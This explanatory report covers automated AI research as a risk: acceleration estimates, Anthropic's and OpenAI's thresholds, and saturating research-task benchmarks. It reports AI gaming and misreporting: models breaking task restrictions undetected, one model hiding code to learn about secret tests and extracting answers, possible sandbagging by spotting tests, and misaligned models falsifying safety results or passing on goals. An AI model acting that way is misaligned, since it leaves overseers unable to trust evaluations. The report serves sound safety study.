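# Automated AI research as a risk: saturated tests, early signs of acceleration, and how to tell whether AI has doubled the pace of progress

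## What automated AI research is and why developers count it as a risk

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do some or all of the engineering and research that produces better AI systems. It ranges from a programmer accepting a line of code that a model proposed to a model designing and training its own successor, which then does the same. No company has reached that last stage. It is called recursive self-improvement, although companies disagree about how much of the process must run without people for the term to apply, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

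Observers also disagree about how significant partial automation is. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on a workshop it held in July 2025, describes two camps. One expects full automation, a rapid rise in capabilities and less human control over the results. The other regards AI in research as "a mundane extension of existing software tools". In their published policies, at least, developers lean toward the first camp. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) notes that by April 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon had all published safety policies that cover the risks of AI improving AI. The matter has since become more pressing. In November 2026 an independent analysis estimated that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as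 a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

### How a frontier model is made, and which steps AI now does

Work on a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, starts with ideas, such as a change to the network's design, a new source of data, or a different way of rewarding good answers. Researchers turn each idea into code and try it on small models, because a trial at full size would cost too much. Most ideas fail or make little difference. Those that work go into a large training run, in which thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers for weeks or months while engineers keep the system running. Staff then evaluate the finished model for abilities and dangers, and use what they find to develop the next round of ideas. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic,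 the maker of the Claude models, divides this work into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next).

AI entered AI research through coding. The first tools completed lines as the programmer typed. From 2023, people asked chatbots for short snippets and copied the output into their editors. Coding agents arrived in 2025. These are programs built on a model that edit whole files, run the code, read the errors and try again. By mid-2026, agents were delegating hours of work to other agents. One measure of the change is the task time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert would take. On software tasks, it was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour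 and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that.

Models now do most of the engineering. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they were merged. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude tested settings one by one, found the obscure debugging flag responsible, and confirmed a fix.

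Research is further behind, and unevenly so. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

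Humans still choose what to work on, and there is less evidence that AI can do this well. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, and asked various models for a better next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. This doesn't show that the model has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic had selected the researchers' mistakes. On 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time.

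ABC News reported that by September 2026 Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when it completes most of the work from a high-level prompt under human supervision. That same month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

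### Compute, software and the pace of progress

A developer can improve its models by using more computation or using it more efficiently. Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a model. Software progress is the gain from better algorithms, data and methods. It is usually measured by how much less compute is needed to reach the same performance, so a method that matches last year's performance with a third of the compute is a threefold gain. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software progress.

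The pace of progress is how much capability a developer's best models gain per unit of calendar time, so doubling it means fitting two normal years of progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, gives an example in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Because these gains multiply, doubling the pace would mean effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year.

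AI researchers can write better training methods, but they cannot quickly build chip factories and power stations. If training compute still only triples in the example, software has to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of software progress in one. Under these assumptions, doubling the overall pace through automated research alone requires tripling the pace of software progress. The even split between hardware and software is plausible. *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, an older talk given at the company, guesses that software drove about half of total progress over the preceding five years.

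### Three speeds that are easy to confuse

Claims that AI "speeds up research" may refer to the speed of a single task, to researcher speedup (how many times faster a researcher's own work goes with AI help), or to the pace of progress. AI can make a single task far faster while barely changing the pace of progress.

Anthropic estimates that the two-hour fix for the crashed training jobs would normally have taken two to three days, which is a speedup of roughly ten in working hours. The same account reports a speedup of 52 times on a test in which Claude rewrites a small training program to make it run faster. That number measures how much faster the program ran, not how much faster research went, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup.

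A large speedup on one task can raise the overall pace of progress only slightly, as an example with invented numbers shows. A researcher spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and AI makes that part 50 times faster. The coding now takes about 20 minutes and the other 24 hours of work are unchanged, so the researcher works about 1.6 times as fast overall. A typical project takes 100 days, of which 30 are researchers' work and 70 are spent waiting for experiments to run on a fixed stock of chips. The speedup cuts the 30 days to 18, so the project takes 88 days and software progress is about 13% faster. Software supplies only half of total progress in the earlier example, so the overall pace rises by less than 7%.

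Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which holds that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic ran into this limit when people there could not review code as fast as Claude produced it. The limit rises as AI takes over more of the parts. If the models in the example also did the researcher's other 24 hours of work at fifty times the speed, the researcher's speedup would rise from 1.6 to 50, and waiting for experiments would account for almost all the remaining time. Better-chosen experiments might shorten that wait too. So a small effect on the pace of research today is weak evidence about the effect of near-complete automation.

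Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 shows a gap of this kind. The median estimate among sixteen technical staff was that Claude Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity. But the company's best estimate, held with low confidence, was that its overall rate of progress had been fairly steady for about a year.

### What developers hope for and what they fear

Developers automate their research partly to save money and keep up with rivals, but also because they expect wider benefits. Anthropic expects systems that can do AI research to have skills that transfer to the rest of science, with large benefits for medicine in particular. It also thinks that sufficiently capable and well-behaved models might solve safety problems that people have been unable to solve. OpenAI has likewise said that self-improving AI could help to align models, meaning to make them act on human values and intentions, though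 it added that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue. Anthropic concedes that progress outside the laboratory would still have limits, because even greater intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use until those decades have passed.

In its February report, Anthropic judged automated research in key fields the most likely of all threats to transform the world. The company had no agreed probability for such a transformation but called it "at least plausible" once AI can do nearly everything that people do to advance research in those fields. It watches AI research more closely than robotics, energy or weapons development because current models are probably best at this kind of work, and because faster progress in AI could bring on all the other dangers at once.

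Oversight may fall behind even if AI research does not speed up. In a paper that grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries, Clymer and colleagues argue that competition will push companies to delegate most software work to agents. Fewer people would then understand how a model was made, and accidents would be harder to notice. When Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer over past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chat service, bugs that excellent engineers had missed. But using the tool also means that Claude is checking code that Claude wrote.

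The other way automated research creates risk is by speeding up progress. Safety researchers need time to test a safeguard, and governments need time to learn that a danger exists. When Clymer and colleagues wrote, the American and British safety institutes examined models only before public release and could not track the models companies used internally, where automated research happens. The talk at Anthropic raised the possibility that progress could speed up just as models become capable enough that established alignment techniques stop working.

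A second fear is that a country or company that automates its research first could extend its lead by using each improvement to make the next one sooner. This could happen even if no AI misbehaves. Anthropic gives the example of an authoritarian regime whose self-reinforcing lead in AI becomes a lead in science, which then gives it new power to wage war and watch its citizens. Theft makes the problem worse, because someone who steals a model that can do AI research can also use it to improve the model.

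A misaligned model, one with goals its makers did not intend, could also shape its successors. Clymer and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Models already generate training data for other models, and that data could pass on dangerous goals. An agent that runs safety experiments could falsify the results, and a model that grades another's behavior could fail to report bad behavior. Anthropic fears that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound in this way, becoming more frequent and less understood with each generation until people lose control.

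These arguments are about what could happen, and they have drawn objections from both directions. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next, and that attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. He describes the past fairly, but this does not settle what happens as the human share of the work shrinks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that Anthropic's list is too mild. He thinks unbounded harm requires neither dangerous goals nor extreme acceleration, and that the company's August 2026 Risk Report hardly discusses what would happen once AI is building AI.

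### The acute case and the early warning

That August report gives figures for the worst version. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic describes a shift to "super-exponential progress", in which automated research compounds and effective compute grows by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion within a year. The company considers this case the most important for its decisions. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, as in the earlier example, a thousandfold gain equals a little more than three normal years of progress, and a ten-billionfold gain equals about ten and a half. "Super-exponential" means that the growth rate itself keeps rising, so the second half of such a year would bring more progress than the first.

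A doubled pace, at 81-fold, falls well short of that. Anthropic therefore treats a doubling caused by automation as a potential early warning, not as proof that the catastrophe has begun. The company worries that the acceleration could continue, with faster research producing models that make research faster still. Whether that loop would sustain itself is a separate and disputed question. The distinction between a warning and a catastrophe has already mattered. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the warning line.

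The usefulness of a warning depends on how much time it leaves to prepare. Clymer and colleagues estimated that most of the necessary safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If the pace of AI progress doubled, AI capabilities would advance as much in two years as they would have in four at the earlier pace.

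## The thresholds developers have set

In a developer's safety policy, a threshold is a capability level or a pace of progress that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both have thresholds for automated AI research. Some are based on what a model can do without people, some on how much it helps the researchers who use it, and some on how fast AI is improving. A company could reach one kind of threshold while still far from another, because researchers can work much faster while the pace of progress barely changes.

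### The current wording

Anthropic's wording took effect on July 8, 2026, in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. For the второй route, the company must observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in aggregate AI capabilities. The new rate must be double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automation, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

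OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) sets two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research, and OpenAI accepts either of two indicators of this. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is achieving a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024.

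The lagging indicator amounts to a fivefold pace, against Anthropic's twofold. In the earlier ninefold example, effective compute would grow about 59,000-fold in a year at a fivefold pace, compared with 81-fold at a twofold pace. The warning would also come late, because after three months at five times the normal pace, a company has already made fifteen months of progress. OpenAI intends High to be the earlier milestone, showing that self-improvement may be starting to speed up. But High is about help to researchers, so reaching it would be little evidence of the pace itself.

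The leading indicator could come sooner, but people don't agree on what it means. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that models already outperform people at some narrow tasks, so OpenAI needs to state what else would make an AI research scientist superhuman. The essay also objects that OpenAI judges for itself whether it has reached the line. Self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI's published report on that model's abilities and risks.

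OpenAI's wording may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model neared the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still using the framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level.

### How Anthropic's threshold changed

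Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had no threshold for AI research. Anthropic added one in October 2024 because models that speed up AI development could bring advances faster than the company could evaluate them. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level once it could do the whole job of "an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It would reach the upper level once it could cause a dramatic acceleration, which already meant two years of progress in one year.

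Anthropic quantified the upper level in 2025. It estimated that between 2018 and early 2024, training compute for frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year, algorithms became 2.8 times as efficient each year, and improvements made after the main training run added a further factor of 3. Multiplying these gives about 35-fold growth in effective compute a year. Two years of progress at that rate in a single year would increase effective compute roughly a thousandfold.

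The entry-level researcher was a more concrete standard, because managers know what a new hire can do. If a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, Anthropic could quickly conclude that it was below both levels. Passing this check was only weak evidence that a model had reached either one. As models improved, the check could no longer rule them out. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a time horizon of 12 hours on software tasks.

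On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold. It added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, the company published version 3.0, a complete rewrite of the policy that dropped the entry-level threshold and kept a form of the upper one. Anthropic would now act when it determined that a model could fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

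The new threshold was harder to test. Its fixed historical period made a stable baseline, but the text no longer included the 35-fold estimate. To decide what a model "could" do to the pace of progress, the company would also have to imagine research that nobody had yet done. Readers also noticed that the sentence might refer to doubling researchers' productivity. On that reading, Anthropic might have met the threshold the day it was published, because the median estimate in the February staff survey was a doubling of productivity.

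Version 3.1, on April 2, specified that the measure was overall progress. Anthropic described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy, but the new version also replaced the baseline. Anthropic would now compare progress with the rate it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". This comparison comes closer to measuring how much difference AI makes, which is what the company wants to know. But nobody can observe that rate once the whole company is using AI, so it has to be estimated. The same version also let the threshold be met by AI replacing the entire research staff, which is much harder than replacing one new hire but easier for people outside the company to recognize.

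The July change excluded a case that the April wording counted as a doubling. Suppose growth in compute and hiring slows so much that progress without AI would have fallen by half, and AI makes up the loss. The pace is the same as before, but double what it would have been without AI. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because if other factors keep cancelling AI's contribution, there may be a strong argument that progress will continue at the same rate.

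So Anthropic added the fastest extended pace from the past as a second baseline. This makes the July test easier to apply, because a company can look up a past pace. The test is also harder to meet, because progress must be double the higher of the two baselines. The July version also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could lead" to it.

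### Do the thresholds move as models approach them?

A common criticism of these policies is that companies rewrite the thresholds when their models come near them. The best evidence is from February 2026, when Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold two weeks after conceding that it was getting hard to show its models were below it. The policy has since included a remark that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with milder safeguards, might be sensible, although the threshold Anthropic removed was one of these. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the February rewrite also ended the company's pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research.

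Anthropic defends the rewrite partly by pointing to competition. In Semafor's account, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which supports the rewrite, adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The company has also argued since 2024 that tests fixed in advance can miss new dangers or set off an alarm too early. In July, it wrote that the doubling threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

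Some evidence supports the defense. Reaching the entry-level threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it was limiting the risk from models with goals of their own. Anthropic published such a report for Opus 4.6 without waiting for the threshold, and version 3.0 has a separate threshold for models that could sabotage the organizations relying on them. Part of the safeguard therefore remained after the threshold that triggered it was gone. The April version also added another way to reach the threshold, which a company trying only to escape it would not have done.

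A revision can also give some risks less attention and others more. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI's 2025 revision downgraded or excluded key areas of risk. But the same revision gave self-improvement its own category. OpenAI separated it from the broader category of model autonomy because a rapid acceleration would be hard to track and its harms might be impossible to undo.

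Even so, Anthropic itself decided to raise its threshold in July, when its models were getting closer to it. The new threshold is still within reach. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic told investors in early November, in a filing for its planned stock-market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### The parts of the doubling test

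Anthropic has broadened its definition of what has to double. In 2025 it was growth in the effective compute of the world's most capable model. Now it is progress in "aggregate capabilities", and the ninefold and 81-fold figures are only an example. The newer term can include gains that are hard to express as compute, but it doesn't specify a measure, and the pace can double by one reasonable measure but not by another. It is also less clear whose progress counts. A company that has fallen behind can double its own pace by catching up, while the world's best models improve no faster than before.

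The baseline can matter as much as the data. An 81-fold gain in one year is exactly double the pace if the baseline is ninefold a year. The same gain is only about 1.24 times the normal pace if the baseline is Anthropic's older estimate of 35-fold for 2018–2024, because 35 raised to the power 1.24 is roughly 81. Anthropic must also decide when AI's contribution to research became significant. If the baseline period runs into 2025, when coding agents arrived, it may include progress that AI had already sped up, which would make the threshold harder to reach.

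Anthropic requires the fastest past pace to have lasted at least three model generations, so that a single lucky release cannot set the baseline. It sets no such minimum for the new pace. The definition of a doubling, two years' progress in one, suggests a year of data, but the company can also act on what it expects. This gives an earlier warning, which matters because a warning that comes a year late is of little use. But the verdict then depends on a forecast by employees of the company that would bear the burden of acting on it.

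The standard for attribution is deliberately low. It need only be plausible that automation caused the doubling, so Anthropic cannot dismiss the threshold merely because hiring or extra compute might be the real cause. The word "substantially" is vaguer. Suppose the pace doubles, and half of the increase comes from AI and half from more chips. AI is then a substantial cause of the doubling, but AI alone would have raised the pace by only half. This meets the threshold if AI must account for a large part of the doubling, but not if AI must be enough to double the pace by itself.

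The requirement that further acceleration seem likely could exclude some real doublings. Under a strict reading, a company would not meet the threshold if AI doubled its pace of progress but the pace then seemed likely to stay at the new level. This follows from Anthropic's aim of catching the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but it means that deciding whether a company has met the threshold requires a forecast as well as a measurement of the past year.

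An invented example shows how much depends on these choices. A company scores its models on a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Before AI contributed much, the company's fastest sustained progress was 14 points a year, over three model generations. In the latest year its best models gained 22 points, 7 in the first half and 15 in the second. Its researchers estimate that the gain would have been only 10 points without AI, because growth in compute has slowed. They believe AI caused the other 12 points and that the acceleration will continue.

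| Reading of the test | New pace (points a year) | Baseline (points a year) | Ratio | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest year against the estimated pace without AI | 22 | 10 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Latest year against the fastest extended pace | 22 | 14 | 1.6 | No |
| Latest six months, at an annual rate, against the fastest extended pace | 30 | 14 | 2.1 | Yes |

This company has met the threshold under the April wording. Its observed progress over the year does not meet the July threshold, because 22 points is less than twice 14. But if its managers expect the pace of the last six months to hold, they expect 30 points over the coming year, which does meet it. The same scores can therefore put the company above or below the July threshold, depending on a forecast that outsiders may never see.

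### A lower bar: Forethought's proposal

*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note from the research organization Forethought that its author called rough, settled more of these points in advance and set a warning level that would be reached earlier. It covers only software progress. Its danger level is AI that could make a developer's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. A developer that used to halve the compute needed for a given result every twelve months would then halve it every four, an eightfold reduction in a year. The note estimates that this would probably require AI to automate more than three-quarters of AI research tasks. The warning level is twice the 2020–23 pace, at which the note recommends that the developer pause unless it already has strong protections.

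Doubling software progress is a lower threshold than doubling overall progress, because software accounts for only part of the total. If software accounts for a share *s* of normal progress, and compute keeps growing as before, then making software progress *k* times as fast makes overall progress (1 − *s*) + *sk* times as fast. If software accounts for half, doubling its pace makes overall progress only 1.5 times as fast, and doubling overall progress requires tripling software progress, as calculated earlier.

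The result does not depend much on the exact split. Anthropic estimates that software, including improvements after the main training run, accounted for about 60% of progress in 2018–2024. At that share, software progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra arrives at a similar range of about 2.5 to 3 times.

Forethought's danger level is thus close to Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic treats an acceleration of this size as a potential early warning, but Forethought would call it dangerous in itself and would want a pause well before it, at about one and a half times the normal overall pace. In the ninefold example, the pause would come when effective compute grows 27-fold in a year instead of 81-fold.

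A developer could meet a lower threshold by luck, so Forethought would require three years' worth of progress, at the 2020–23 pace, within 18 months. A developer that normally halves its compute needs each year would have to cut them eightfold in that time. As in Anthropic's policy, AI need only be a plausible cause. If AI is very likely the cause, luck is less likely to explain the result, and Forethought would accept one year's progress in six months. Anthropic's test does not vary the required length of the record with the strength of the evidence that AI is the cause. Forethought also thinks a developer that sees three years of progress in 18 months should pause at least temporarily while it works out the cause, since faster progress may call for many of the same protections even if AI is not behind it.

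The drawback of long records is delay. If software progress suddenly tripled in speed, the 18-month test would take nine months to trigger, because nine months at the normal pace and nine at triple speed add up to three years of normal progress. The six-month version would take three months. In both cases, the developer would already be at the danger level when the warning came.

Forethought acknowledges that a sudden jump would defeat this warning, and proposes a second one based on what models can do. A developer would give each new model, say, ten AI research tasks to complete on its own. As long as the model could not do five of them, the developer could argue that a large acceleration was implausible. The developer could start with easy tasks and replace them with harder ones as models came close to passing. Developers can use this argument only while there are still tasks that models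 fail.

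## Tests of research tasks, why they saturated, and what replaced them

Until late 2025, Anthropic's main evidence that its models could not automate AI research was that they failed tests built from research tasks. Then the models began to pass, and a few months later METR had the same problem with its own, harder tasks. By the autumn of 2026, both organizations were relying more on other evidence, some of it from newer tests in which a model has to diagnose a real failure or decide which experiment to run next.

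### How a task test works

A task test gives a model a job that a research engineer might do, such as making a piece of training code run faster. The model gets the code, a computer and a time limit. A scoring rule, usually a program, then scores the finished work. For comparison, the testers have human experts do the same job, or estimate how long an expert would need to reach a given score. The developer then picks a cut-off and treats a model that scores below it as too weak to be dangerous.

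METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, is an early example. It has seven tasks, each scored so that the model's starting program gets 0 and a strong expert solution gets 1. For the human baseline, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The comparison depended heavily on the time allowed, so a claim that a model beats experts means little without the number of hours the experts had. With two hours, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

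CORE-Bench, which researchers at Princeton University released the same year, tests a more basic skill. An agent receives the code and data behind a published paper, and must get the code running and answer questions about the output. The 270 tasks come from 90 papers, and the best agent at release completed 21% of the hardest ones. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, declared it solved. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% inside one agent program and 78% inside another, and the second score rose to 95% after the team corrected grading errors by hand.

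Anthropic's internal suite is similar, with cut-offs tied to the company's safety policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 describes six kinds of task and gives estimates of how long an expert would need for most of them. One task is to speed up a kernel, a small program that carries out a single operation on a chip. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about an hour to make this kernel 4 times as fast, and about eight hours to make it 200 times as fast. It set the cut-off at 100 times as fast.

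| Task | Cut-off | Estimated expert time | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel | 100 times as fast | between 1 and 8 hours | 252 times (best run) |
| Forecast a time series, easy version | error of 5.8 or less | 4 hours | 5.66 |
| Forecast a time series, hard version | error of 5.3 or less | not given | 5.71 (missed) |
| Build tools that help a weaker model succeed at a text-based task | 0.9 | 8 hours | 0.975 (best run) |
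| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times as fast | 4 to 8 hours | 16.5 times |
| Train a four-legged robot to move | 12 | 4 hours | 19.5 (best run) |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex tests | 90% passed | 40 hours | 69.4% (missed) |

Opus 4.5 passed every task that Anthropic rated at eight hours or less. On the text-based task, its best runs cleared the cut-off but its average score did not. Anthropic often counts the best result, sometimes from whichever version of the model did best, because a test meant to rule out a danger should measure the most a model can do.

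A second internal suite is closer to a researcher's job, with tasks that include scaled-down versions of projects Anthropic's researchers have worked on. The overall score is a weighted average that favors the better tasks and those covering the most important skills. Anthropic set the cut-off at 0.6 and was confident that a model scoring lower could not replace an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604.

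The same model, Opus 4.5, narrowly failed a test meant to check for a lower level of ability. Anthropic used 45 software repairs from a public benchmark called SWE-bench Verified, each of which should take an engineer more than an hour. The cut-off was half, and Opus 4.5 solved 21. Since a model can evidently pass tests for the higher level before it passes the test for the lower one, the cut-offs are a rough guide to how far along a model is.

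Scores kept rising after that, as the 52-fold speedup of training code mentioned earlier shows. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February Risk Report, notes that most of the company's tests of autonomy had saturated. Anthropic had expected this, and the summary of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists new ways of assessing research ability among the company's hopes for the future, "especially as current methods saturate". When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it still judged the model to be well below its human engineers, but it could no longer base that judgment on the old cut-offs.

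### What a failure proves and what a pass does not

Like Anthropic's earlier check on two-to-eight-hour software tasks, these cut-offs can rule out a capability but not confirm it. A model that fails at the short tasks in a junior researcher's day cannot do the whole job, but one that passes may still be unable to, because the job includes work the test does not cover.

Opus 4.5, for example, had passed most of the cut-offs, but Anthropic thought it would not stay coherent over several weeks of work and could not investigate problems and work with colleagues as a junior researcher does. None of the 18 heavy users the company then surveyed believed the model could fully replace a junior researcher. Anthropic had a rule for models that failed the tests, but for models that passed, it had written only that scores above 0.6 "would require closer scrutiny".

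A failed test shows that a model lacks an ability only if the test drew out the model's best performance. Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench with one set of software around it and 78% with another, so anyone who had seen only the lower score would have badly underestimated it. A model might also do badly on purpose. In METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit and colleagues report that recent models are getting better at distinguishing alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looks fake. This skill would make it easier for a model to hide its abilities, but it does not show that any model has done so.

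High scores can also mislead. Anthropic dropped two versions of its kernel task that restricted which shortcuts a model could use. The software that ran the test kept prompting the model to look for improvements, and the model often broke the restrictions in ways the grader did not detect. The scores therefore reflected both skill and a tendency to ignore instructions.

METR had worse trouble of this kind with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) describes one task in which the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests, and another in which it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. Its estimate of how long a task the model could complete depended heavily on whether it counted these attempts and how many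 it had caught.

### Why the tests saturated

People usually call a test saturated when scores bunch up near the maximum, as they did on CORE-Bench. A test used to rule out a danger stops working sooner, once every new model scores above the cut-off. The kernel task has no maximum score, so better models can still score higher, but it cannot rule out the danger for any model above the cut-off. Raising the cut-off would help only if Anthropic had reason to think that a researcher-level model would clear the new one too.

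The obvious answer is to write harder tasks, which for most of this work means longer ones. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original measurements mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. Longer tasks quickly become expensive. At $119 an hour, the rate one recent test used for its experts, an eight-hour attempt costs about $950 and a month of full-time work costs about $19,000. Twenty month-long tasks with three people on each would cost more than $1.1 million, not including computing or failed attempts. The testers would also wait a month for their baseline while the models kept improving.

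METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set an upper bound by testing alone. METR still judged that Mythos 5 could probably not automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on weaknesses it had seen, such as misread instructions and a poor choice of what to measure in an open-ended research task. It also relied on some information from Anthropic, which suggested that the model was roughly on trend.

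By September, METR was relying even more on evidence from the company it was assessing. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 drew mainly on what Anthropic gave it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff (METR, 2026). METR's own tests were a small addition. This dependence is a problem caused by saturation, separate from the statistical ones.

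Tests also favor work that is easy to grade, and longer tasks alone would not change that. A program can check whether code runs faster, but it cannot easily check whether a research direction was worth a year's work. Test designers therefore choose jobs with a clear right answer or score. Developers can also most easily train a model on these jobs by trial and error, rewarding it whenever the check passes, so the tests fill up with the tasks models are best at. Even in programming, a passing grade can overstate the quality of the work. METR found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' SWE-bench Verified fixes that passed the automatic tests.

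### Task time horizons

A single cut-off gives a yes or a no. METR's task time horizon uses the same kind of task but reports a length, so it can keep rising as models improve. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% version. They timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. It can be written as

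*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance that the model succeeds, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls off. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. For a horizon of 16 hours and *b* set to 1 for simplicity, the model would succeed on 94% of one-hour tasks, 67% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. A 16-hour horizon is therefore a long way from reliably doing two days of work.

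The horizon becomes hard to measure once it exceeds the length of the longest tasks in the suite. Suppose the longest are ten tasks of eight hours each. The formula gives an average of 6.7 successes on them for a 16-hour horizon and 8 for a 32-hour horizon. Doubling the horizon therefore adds only about 1.3 expected successes, while luck typically moves the result by about 1.5. The testers can still fit a curve, but they are extrapolating from very few failures.

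This is roughly what happened to METR's measurements. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the measure's developers. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could only estimate at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, that interval covers almost eleven months of progress. It is consistent with a model weaker than Opus 4.6 or one well ahead of anything METR had measured. In April, Lee (2026) had already warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

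METR has since rebuilt the measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update on November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and note in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, and models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

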